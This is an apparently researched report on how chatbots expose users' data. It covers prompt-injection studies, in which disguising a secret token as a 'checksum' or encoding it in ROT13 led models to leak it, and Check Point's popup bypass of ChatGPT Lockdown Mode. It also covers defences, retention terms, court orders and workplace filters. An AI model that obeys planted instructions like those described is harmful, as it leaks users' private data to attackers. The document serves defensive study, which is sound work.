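Published counts of "incidents" can include demonstrations, so they don't show how many thefts have occurred. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated entry in a public database, classifies CoSnitch as an incident partly because researchers had demonstrated it. The entry also lists the affected product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, whereas Varonis describes a flaw in Copilot Personal. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that many involved several stages of attack, but their paper puts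 the number at at least 21 in one place and at least 15 in another. Their total combines research with real events.

Planted instructions exist outside the laboratory. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. About 80% came from the websites' own operators. Many were attempts to protect content from AI programs or detect their visits, while others were meant to improve a company's or person's reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers.

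The search used known phrases, so it would miss instructions disguised as ordinary business email, like those in EchoLeak, and the true number is probably higher. It also covered only public web pages, and results for private mailboxes could be quite different.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, which helps a model distinguish the main text from hidden notes, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An attacker who prepares for a particular target may succeed more often. Yang and colleagues reached 72% with instructions they wrote for one chatbot and one expected request.

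## Defences against planted instructions

Most defences against planted instructions aim to remove part of the "lethal trifecta" of private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Training makes the model less likely to obey the instructions but leaves all three in place. A detector removes any attacker's text it recognises. Narrower permissions reduce the private data the assistant can reach, while approval rules and blocked connections restrict what it can send out. Some newer designs divide the work so that no single part of the assistant has all three.

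### Training the model

Developers can show a model many planted instructions during training and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. The team began with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no such defence. They planted an instruction in an email or a calendar entry and had attack programs rewrite it repeatedly, keeping the wordings that most often made Gemini send out a private detail, such as a passport number. In every setting, at least one of the three main programs found a wording that worked in more than 70% of the conversations held back for testing. A highly successful wording could cost less than $10 to produce.

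Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on such instructions, which made it harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. Shi and colleagues still consider training insufficient on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack. They also warn against assuming that a more capable model is safer. A model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's, while a weaker model may leak nothing only because it fails at the task.

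### How rewording changes the result

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested how far a model's resistance depends on wording. Each model was given a fake secret token, told to send it only to one trusted address, and asked to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the token somewhere else. The tools only recorded what the model tried to do, so no data left the machine.

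The researchers first used ten standard attacks, such as a direct order or an instruction hidden in the page's code. They then tried eight versions of one attack, seven of which presented the theft as routine. In one version, they called the token a checksum, a short code for detecting errors, and said every summary had to include it. In another, they gave the attacker's server an address similar to the trusted one.

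| Model | Success of the ten standard attacks | Success of the eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. They are also averages over wordings the researchers chose, and the results depended on the wording. GPT-4o leaked the token every time the planted instructions described it as a checksum, but never when they described it as a login credential.

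GPT-4o's leak rate also depended on how the checksum request was worded, ranging from 0% to 100% across five rewordings. An attacker who tried three of the five would have succeeded at least once about 96% of the time. Finding a new disguise that worked was much harder, and 13 new ones failed in all 130 attempts.

In tests on GPT-4o, a stricter confidentiality rule prevented all such leaks only when it included the phrase "in any form". The eight versions succeeded 38.1% of the time with no rule and 31.9% under the researchers' standard rule, which barred GPT-4o from sending the token anywhere but the trusted address. A longer rule told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", and the rate fell to 0%. When the researchers listed specific forbidden acts but left out "in any form", the rate was 48.8%.

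The same test gave 40.0% in one run and 31.9% in another, so the standard rule may have had no effect. For the same reason, the 48.8% does not prove that a list of forbidden acts makes leaks more likely. The fall to 0% is too large to be chance, but an operator can't rely on three words that worked on one old model against one set of attacks.

The position of a rule can matter too. Shi and colleagues found that a warning against revealing private information, placed at the end of the prompt after the retrieved text, worked much better than an explanation of prompt injection placed before the retrieved text. But this warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to.

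Specialised training did not solve the wording problem either. SecAlign, a published method, trains a model to treat text from a separate input channel as data. In Rahman and Kim's test, it stopped a simple "ignore previous instructions" attack in all 20 trials, but 32.5% of the attempts with the eight versions still worked. SecAlign's training did not cover guarding a secret in an assistant with tools, so the result shows how poorly its protection carries over to a new task.

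ChatGPT did much better than GPT-4o alone. The researchers put some of the same pages online, asked ChatGPT to summarise them and found no leaks in 48 trials, although a true leak rate of up to about 7% could produce that result by chance. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else in the product explained the difference.

### Rates for current models

Newer models from the largest developers resist far more attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the December 2026 figures from its public tracker. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for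 OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

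The tests may not all have used the same attacks, so small differences in the results don't show which model is more resistant. But the two open-weight models, Kimi and Nemotron, did so much worse than the others that differences in the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap. Anyone who runs such a model on their own servers needs other defences around it.

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's in that test, but only about one-third of Sol's in Gray Swan's. OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, for both training and internal testing, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such rates describe attempts in test environments,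 not the probability of a real breach.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker sends 200 emails, each with an independent chance of success. The probability that all 200 fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, which was released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. It overestimates the risk of a long series, probably because some situations resist almost every attempt while others fail early. Even so, the success rate after 100 attempts was more than 13 times the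 rate for a single one.

The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced that to 57.1%.

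### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program that checks incoming text for planted instructions. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o mini judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages with the eight versions of the attack and none of the clean pages. The same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials with those versions, but it could recognise the attack when that was its only task. The researchers had told the detector exactly what to look for, and they regard its perfect score as an upper limit.

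A detector can miss almost all attacks if it looks for the wrong feature. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that flags text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, such as a string of random tokens. With the filter set to flag 1% of harmless text, their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Most of their attack programs wrote ordinary sentences, which this kind of filter is not designed to catch.

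Shi and colleagues also let the attack programs practise against each defence. They tested three programs against eight defences, four of them detectors. In 16 of the 24 pairs, the attack did at least as well after practice as before. A test with a fixed list of old attacks can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

Even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false when attacks are rare, and the same problem affects an observer looking for a rare topic in encrypted traffic. Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious messages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Every 10,000 messages will produce, on average, 0.99 correct alarms and 99.99 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms are correct. If the assistant discards every flagged message, the user loses about 100 harmless messages for each attack stopped. If it asks the user to check flagged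 messages, the user may soon approve them without looking.

Anthropic combines a detector with a second program that blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attacker has to get past both. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 test scenarios with them. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

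### Permissions and approval

Narrower permissions limit the damage even if the model follows an attacker's instructions, because it cannot leak files it has no access to. But an assistant that summarises email has to read email, so blocking its access to all private data would make it useless.

Requiring the user's approval before a chatbot sends anything restricts how data can leave. OpenAI tested this in simulated office applications, using ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. A "confirmation policy" in the model's instructions listed the actions that needed the user's approval. With this policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5%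 with it).

These tests cover mistakes in general, so the percentages don't measure how often planted instructions succeed. They do suggest that leaving the decision to the model is a weakness, since a model that doesn't detect a leak is unlikely to request approval. The application can instead require approval for every outgoing action, but the developer must cover every route, which Microsoft had not done in Copilot Cowork.

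### Blocking the way out

An application can also refuse to send data to any address outside a short approved list, known as an allow-list. Rahman and Kim report an attack success rate of 0% against this defence, but that result follows from their definition of a leak as sending the token to an address that was not on the list.

The researchers compared the allow-list with a filter that searched outgoing text for the token. When the planted instruction was to write the token backwards, GPT-4o got it past the filter every time. The researchers then updated the filter to decode reversed text and several other encodings. Tokens written in ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, still got through in every trial. An allow-list doesn't check the content of a message, so no encoding can get around it.

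The list also blocks legitimate requests to unlisted sites, which makes it a poor fit for an assistant that has to browse widely. Data can still leak through approved sites. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data through Microsoft services that were on such a list and would contact other addresses on request.

### Separating the reader from the tools

Another design divides the assistant into a planner and a reader, which can be two copies of the same model. The planner chooses the tool calls using the user's request and private data, and never receives the untrusted page. The reader summarises the page but has no private data. A planted instruction can still distort the summary, but it cannot control what the planner sends.

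Rahman and Kim built a simplified CaMeL, an earlier design of this kind, using Llama 3.1 8B. None of 80 attempts with the eight versions succeeded, compared with 21.2% when one model did everything. Nine of ten ordinary summaries still contained the key facts. The protection may not be perfect. The paper reports no leaks in 100 attempts with the standard attacks, but elsewhere mentions one planner error in 100.

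This design suits summarising a page because the planner does not need the page's contents. But if a user asks the assistant to do whatever an accountant's email requests, the planner cannot choose the right tool without some information from the email, and text that can influence its choice can also mislead it. In its developers' tests, CaMeL lost more usefulness on tasks like this.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

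ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that closes many of the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and calls it unnecessary for most users.

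In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so it cannot leak data by requesting an address on an attacker's server. The mode also turns off Deep Research, which compiles reports from online sources, and Agent Mode, which carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and code in its Canvas editor cannot use the network. OpenAI calls the restrictions "deterministic" because the software applies them whatever the model writes.

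According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, users can still upload files, save memories and share conversations with the mode on. The mode does not change whether OpenAI may train on their chats, and it does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A planted instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

In large organisations, administrators must decide separately which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to treat reading from an app differently from writing to it. Reading from a trusted app can bring secrets into the conversation but creates nothing that an attacker could see, whereas writing can leak a secret if an attacker can view the result, such as a comment on a shared document.

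OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent all data theft. Willison (2026) infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. The inference is fair because users would have little reason to give up live browsing if the model could reliably ignore planted instructions.

### How Check Point bypassed it

On 5 November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* described a flaw Check Point found in the app around the model. ChatGPT can write a web page and preview it inside the conversation. The page's code could be hostile, so OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated frame that could not read the app's stored data. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that the sandbox also asked for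 the user's approval before the page contacted an outside server.

OpenAI had not applied the same protection to popup windows. ChatGPT intercepted the page's direct attempts to open them, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups and let them run outside it. Check Point's researchers put a second frame inside the page and used its unmodified function for opening windows to open a popup, which could then send data to their server.

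In the most serious demonstration, the victim only had to chat with a malicious custom GPT. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, opened the popup without waiting for a click. The victim's messages then went to the researchers' server with no sign on the screen. Better resistance to planted text might not have prevented this, because whoever creates a custom GPT writes its instructions and doesn't need to plant any.

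On 18 September, seven weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI removed the two permissions that allowed the attack. Check Point repeated the attack and confirmed that it no longer worked. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, the research does not document any mass theft of real conversations.

In late October, the company Parameter Labs described another flaw in the preview that could let an attacker take over an account by sending someone a link to a shared chat and getting them to click the preview once.

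### Restrictions enforced outside the model

Planted instructions cannot add permissions to a sandbox. After OpenAI removed the popup permissions, no rewording of the malicious page could restore them, whereas further training would only have made a model less likely to follow the page's instructions. Restrictions in the surrounding software are also easier to check, because a tester can look for a forbidden connection without trying thousands of prompts.

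These defences protect only the routes their designers have covered. Lockdown Mode restricted browsing and downloads, but data could still leave through the preview. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a similar oversight in March. The supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a hidden connection to the public internet, and a single malicious prompt could use it to send out a user's messages and files.

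Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control in one layer of an AI system cannot detect an attack confined to another. Blocking an attack is easier than detecting it. Lockdown Mode can stop a theft without recognising the instruction that caused it, but it has to control the connection the attacker uses.

Developers can make such gaps less likely by blocking every outside connection and then allowing only the few that a feature needs. If they switch off risky features one by one, each new feature may open a route that nobody has thought to close. They also have to enforce the rule on the user's device, because a popup sends its requests directly from the user's computer and a block on OpenAI's servers does not stop them.

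## Retention promises, privacy settings and workplace filters

Defenses against outside attackers do not limit the provider, which receives the text from users themselves. The provider's own terms mostly determine what it may do with that text, and users have to trust the provider to follow them.

### What the main chatbots' terms allow

Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared the consumer terms, help pages and settings of five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). He collected them between 1 and 23 February 2026. He did not audit the companies' systems, so the table shows only what the companies allow themselves to do.

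| Chatbot | Training on chats | Stated cost of opting out | How long the company keeps reviewed or flagged chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | None | No separate period given | US test on the Free and Go plans |
| Gemini | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Loss of chat history | Reviewed chats for up to 3 years | None |
| Claude | On by default | None | Flagged chats for up to 2 years | None |
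| Grok | On by default | None | No separate period given | None in the chat, though Elon Musk has announced plans |
| DeepSeek | Allowed, but the default is unclear | Unclear | No separate period given | None disclosed |

All five companies reserve the right to have people read some conversations, for example to investigate misuse. Google gives the plainest warning, telling Gemini users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". It separates a chat from the user's account before review, but the reviewed copy remains even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic also removes the user's ID. Even so, details in a chat can still identify the user, and users normally can't find out whether a reviewer has read their chat.

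Some settings combine choices that users might want to make separately. Gemini users who want to return to old conversations must leave on the setting that also permits training. Claude users who allow training also let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days, unless they delete the conversation. X's terms, revised in January 2026, give the company a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose", which Christakis thinks may weaken Grok's training opt-out.

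This comparison did not cover Microsoft and Meta, but a Stanford study of six American companies, including both, found that all six trained on consumer chats by default. Some offered no way to opt out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*.

All five companies in Christakis's comparison say they don't sell users' data, but they share it with contractors and suppliers. Users usually cannot tell which of these can read their conversations.

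OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By March, it had announced plans to show them to all American users of its free and low-cost tiers, according to Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*. By default, OpenAI can choose advertisements using a person's past chats and saved memories as well as the current conversation. Switching off personalisation limits the choice to the current conversation. OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. It added this to its privacy policy on 30 April, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*.

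Companies can also change their promises. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user submitted feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, less than two years before the advertising test began.

Providers typically don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company does not train on business data by default. On its Enterprise and Edu plans, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal account may let the provider train on it, which the employer's account would have prevented.

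### What each privacy control does

A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's history, creates no memories and shows no advertisements, and OpenAI does not train on it. OpenAI still receives the text and normally keeps it for up to 30 days, and a court order during that time could stop its deletion. Grok's Private Chat has a similar 30-day limit. Gemini can hold conversations for up to 72 hours even with "Keep Activity" off.

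Private modes may also reduce tracking by other companies. Jazlan and colleagues found no leaks of conversation content or identity to outside companies in private mode, unlike in normal sessions.

A training opt-out covers new conversations but cannot remove the influence of old ones from a model already trained. It also does not stop storage or human review. Most providers reserve the right to use chats for safety purposes, and Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to improve the programs that detect harmful content. In ChatGPT and Grok, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out.

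When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. When someone deletes a conversation with Google's chatbot, any copy that reviewers have already received is not deleted. Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation for two years and the score from its safety software for seven years. The score shows that something in the conversation set off a warning, but doesn't contain the conversation itself.

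Zero data retention goes further, because the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers at all. OpenAI offers it by agreement to business customers who build on its models. A later break-in or court order then cannot recover past text from the provider, but an intruder could still copy prompts as they arrive. The agreement binds only the provider, so the customer's own app may still keep a log. The canary tests also showed that a router's zero-retention flag may not bind the next company in the chain.

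### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. Other news organisations later brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, since some might reproduce their articles, but OpenAI was routinely deleting conversations. By late May 2025, the court had ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

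The order affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It covered conversations, including deleted ones, from users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as data from customers who used OpenAI's models in their own software without a zero-data-retention agreement. Customers with such an agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. The order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans.

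*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from its general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, mostly those of news sites. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had restricted access to the older logs to a small legal and security team.

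The publishers also initially asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, but the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* explains that the court distinguished these users from people whose calls the police intercept, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

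OpenAI lost its appeal and complied. It first removed or masked names and other personal details, and it restricted what the publishers could copy or print. These measures reduce the risk to users, but as with Google's human reviewers, an unusual enough story can identify someone whose name is missing. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You? Part 2* (Christakis, 2026) reports that within three months the publishers were seeking another 108 million conversations.

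The parties are now arguing over whether OpenAI preserved enough evidence. On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to penalise the company, accusing it of hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The New York Daily News, itself a plaintiff, reported that they accuse OpenAI of destroying millions of chat histories (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*). OpenAI calls the allegations false. It opposed the request on 14 August and denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

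Both sides now use the conversations as evidence. In a filing on 23 October, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that this is OpenAI's argument, not a court finding. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide their main claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

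### Other lawsuits and the police

People can also lose control of their chats in their own legal disputes. Christakis warns that in an ordinary divorce or employment case, the other side can demand relevant conversations. American law protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers, but it has no equivalent protection for conversations with chatbots.

Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) describes a criminal case in which the defendant had asked a chatbot for reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. Judge Rakoff refused to treat about 31 of the resulting documents as privileged. A ruling in another case, Warner, conflicts with this one. Christakis concludes that American law has not settled whether using a chatbot removes the separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit.

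Police can obtain stored conversations with subpoenas, court orders or warrants. They can also ask a provider to preserve chats, including temporary ones, before it deletes them. A warrant normally requires a judge to find good reason to suspect a crime, while a subpoena can require less. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that police should always need a warrant, because people reasonably expect privacy when they ask a chatbot about abortion pills or an abusive partner. Christakis also warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would ask a provider to identify everyone who had entered a certain prompt.

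A provider can also report a user to the police without being asked. In a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI contacted the FBI after a user repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, TechSpot reports, citing a police affidavit. Local police identified the woman and found that the user had sent her anonymous messages. Such a referral may prevent violence, but a mistaken one can send armed police to someone who is not dangerous. Companies publish almost nothing about how many conversations they refer or how often those referrals are mistaken.

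### Why the country matters

The location of a company and its servers affects which governments can demand the data. VSD did not name the law behind its warning about Chinese state access, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which gives officials a basis for demanding data. The law is not evidence that they have read DeepSeek users' conversations. Chats stored in the United States are also within a government's reach, as the New York order showed.

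European data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after they told it that European law did not apply to them. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner declared DeepSeek's transfers of German users' data to China unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google, which could remove it from their app stores.

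These actions concern DeepSeek's own app. A company that runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send any conversations to China. The user's location can matter too. The New York court released OpenAI from keeping older logs because the requests had come from Europe, not because OpenAI had stored the logs there.

### Limiting what employees send

Organisations can reduce what employees send to a chatbot provider, but they cannot change the provider's terms after an employee has sent it a confidential file. Samsung banned ChatGPT. A ban prevents people from using the chatbot on company systems, but the organisation also loses its benefits. A less drastic approach is to provide an approved business account and block personal ones on work computers. This gives the organisation control over whether its data is used for training and how long it is kept, but its administrators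 may be able to read what employees write.

Many employees enter confidential material into AI tools. Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, studied seven million workers and classified 34.8% of the data they submitted to these tools as sensitive. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure. The figure depends on Cyberhaven's own definition of "sensitive", and the company has a commercial interest in a high number.

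Access rights limit what employees can paste into a chatbot, because they can't copy from a file they can't open. But an employee who needs a customer's file for work can still paste it in. Many organisations therefore add a data-loss filter, which checks text for sensitive data before it leaves a work computer or the company's network, then blocks the text or replaces the sensitive parts.

### One email through a filter

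Suppose a garden-furniture shop receives this email:

"I'm Oona Farrow, and you charged my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111, twice. Please ring me on 555 0163, not at work. I'm the only pharmacist in Nether Sallow, and my staff don't know about the chemotherapy. My account password is still blue kettle."

An employee pastes a message into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply. A workplace filter first looks for text in a known format, such as a phone number or 16 digits in a row. To check whether the 16 digits could be a card number, the filter doubles every second digit, starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and then adds up all the digits. A valid card number gives a total that ends in zero. The total here is 30, so the digits could be a card number.

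A second program, trained to recognise names, finds "Oona Farrow". The filter replaces the name, card number and phone number with the labels NAME-1, CARD-1 and PHONE-1, and keeps a list of the originals on the shop's computer. The chatbot writes a reply to NAME-1, and the shop's software puts the real name back before the employee reads it.

The rest of the email goes to the provider unchanged. Anyone who knows Nether Sallow can identify its only pharmacist and learn about her cancer treatment. The filter also misses the password, which looks like two ordinary words. If Farrow had written her card number in words or attached a photograph of her bank statement, a filter that only looks for digits in text would have missed those too.

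A stricter filter would make the chatbot less useful. Removing every place name would protect Farrow's identity, but the chatbot could no longer suggest a customer's nearest branch. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the card check, so the filter would also hide some parcel-tracking numbers that the chatbot needs.

### How well filters work

Raz and colleagues identify similar weaknesses in real filters. Specialist language can get past a filter that looks for confidential subjects, while broader rules block harmless text. Employees can also avoid the filter by using a personal phone. Their review gives no error rates for workplace filters, so how much a typical organisation would gain from one is unclear. Deliberate disguises, such as the simple cipher that got past Rahman and Kim's filter, are even harder to catch.

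A filter that classifies messages by meaning often has to process the whole text. If an employee asks a chatbot about their own illness during a break, the filter processes that question too. An employer that stores blocked messages for investigation creates a collection of secrets that staff or intruders could read. Checking messages on the employee's computer and recording only the type of match would reveal less, but would make false alarms harder for investigators to recognise.

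### Marked files

Raz and colleagues propose marking confidential files so that an AI service can recognise them without judging what they are about. One method changes characters in ways a reader wouldn't notice, such as by replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The changes form a code that identifies the file. When someone uploads or pastes the text, a filter at the AI service checks for the code and can block the request before the model reads it.

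The other method creates decoy documents and hides the code in their choice of words. GPT-2 generates each document, and at each step the code selects one of several likely next words. A decoder with the same model can determine which choices the code required. Adding compatible character changes gives the service a second way to find the code.

The researchers recovered every code after ordinary handling and routine text clean-up. With the decoy documents, they recovered 97% of the codes after changes meant to remove them, but a poor combination of methods reduced this to zero. The check produced no false alarms because an unmarked file is extremely unlikely to contain a valid code by chance.

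However, the filter works only if the AI service agrees to run it. Marking works best for files that the organisation controls. Farrow's email would arrive without a code, so the shop would have to add one before an employee copied the text. A photograph of the text or a summary in the employee's own words would not contain the hidden characters.

### Running a model locally

An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no provider receives its conversations to train on, review, store or use for advertising. The shop could give such a model Farrow's whole email, including the details that the filter missed, without disclosing it to another company.

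The shop would, however, take on the provider's work, and would need suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. Christakis notes that local models are usually smaller and less capable, and often lack web search, memory and other tools. The shop's own logs could still leak, and a court could still order it to hand them over. If the shop connected the model to email and the web, it would also need to defend against planted instructions, which some open-weight models resist poorly.

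## Encrypted chatbots that the provider cannot read

Confidential computing aims to combine the privacy of a locally run model with the abilities of a larger one. The model runs on the provider's servers inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed so that the server's operator cannot read the data being processed there. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses this method.

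### Incognito Chat and its rollout

Meta first used Private Processing in 2025 to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with the Meta AI assistant. The mode accepts only text. When the user closes the chat or locks the phone, the conversation disappears and the assistant loses its context. Ordinary chats with Meta AI still reach Meta in readable form.

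Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promised the incognito mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app "over the coming months". According to Financial Express' *WhatsApp’s Incognito AI Chat explained*, the rollout began in the United States in May, with India to follow. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that Meta's launch page still had the same wording in mid-August and warned that availability might vary. Meta also plans Side Chat, which will let users privately ask the assistant about a conversation with other people. WhatsApp was testing it in early July, according to TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026).

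### How a request travels

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, describes each step. The system is designed to hide both what the user writes and who is writing. Hiding the user's identity matters even if nobody can read the text, because the hardware protection might fail on one machine. If Meta's software could identify the user behind each request, a dishonest employee could send a chosen person's requests to that machine.

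The phone first has to prove that it is running the real WhatsApp app without revealing whose phone it is. It creates a token and scrambles it, and Meta's servers sign the scrambled version. The phone then unscrambles the token, which still carries a valid signature. When the phone uses the token later, Meta can check the signature but cannot match the token to the one it signed. Meta could still identify users by signing each user's token with a different key, so phones get the list of valid keys from another company, Fastly, and check that Meta used one of them.

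Fastly also runs a relay between the phone and Meta, using a method called Oblivious HTTP. The phone wraps its encrypted request in a second layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove, and sends it to Fastly. Fastly removes the phone's IP address and passes the request on. The gateway removes the outer layer, checks the token and selects a TEE.

Some features use the relay only while setting up the connection. Later messages may go straight to the selected TEE through Meta's network, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. The messages remain encrypted, and Meta says choosing machines at random and limiting repeat attempts still prevent it from steering a particular user to a particular machine.

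Before sending any text, the phone checks what software the TEE is running, a step called remote attestation. The server's AMD processor has already calculated a short code from the software, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters the program. The phone sends a random number, and the TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys. AMD's security chip then signs a report that covers the measurement, the new public key and the random number.

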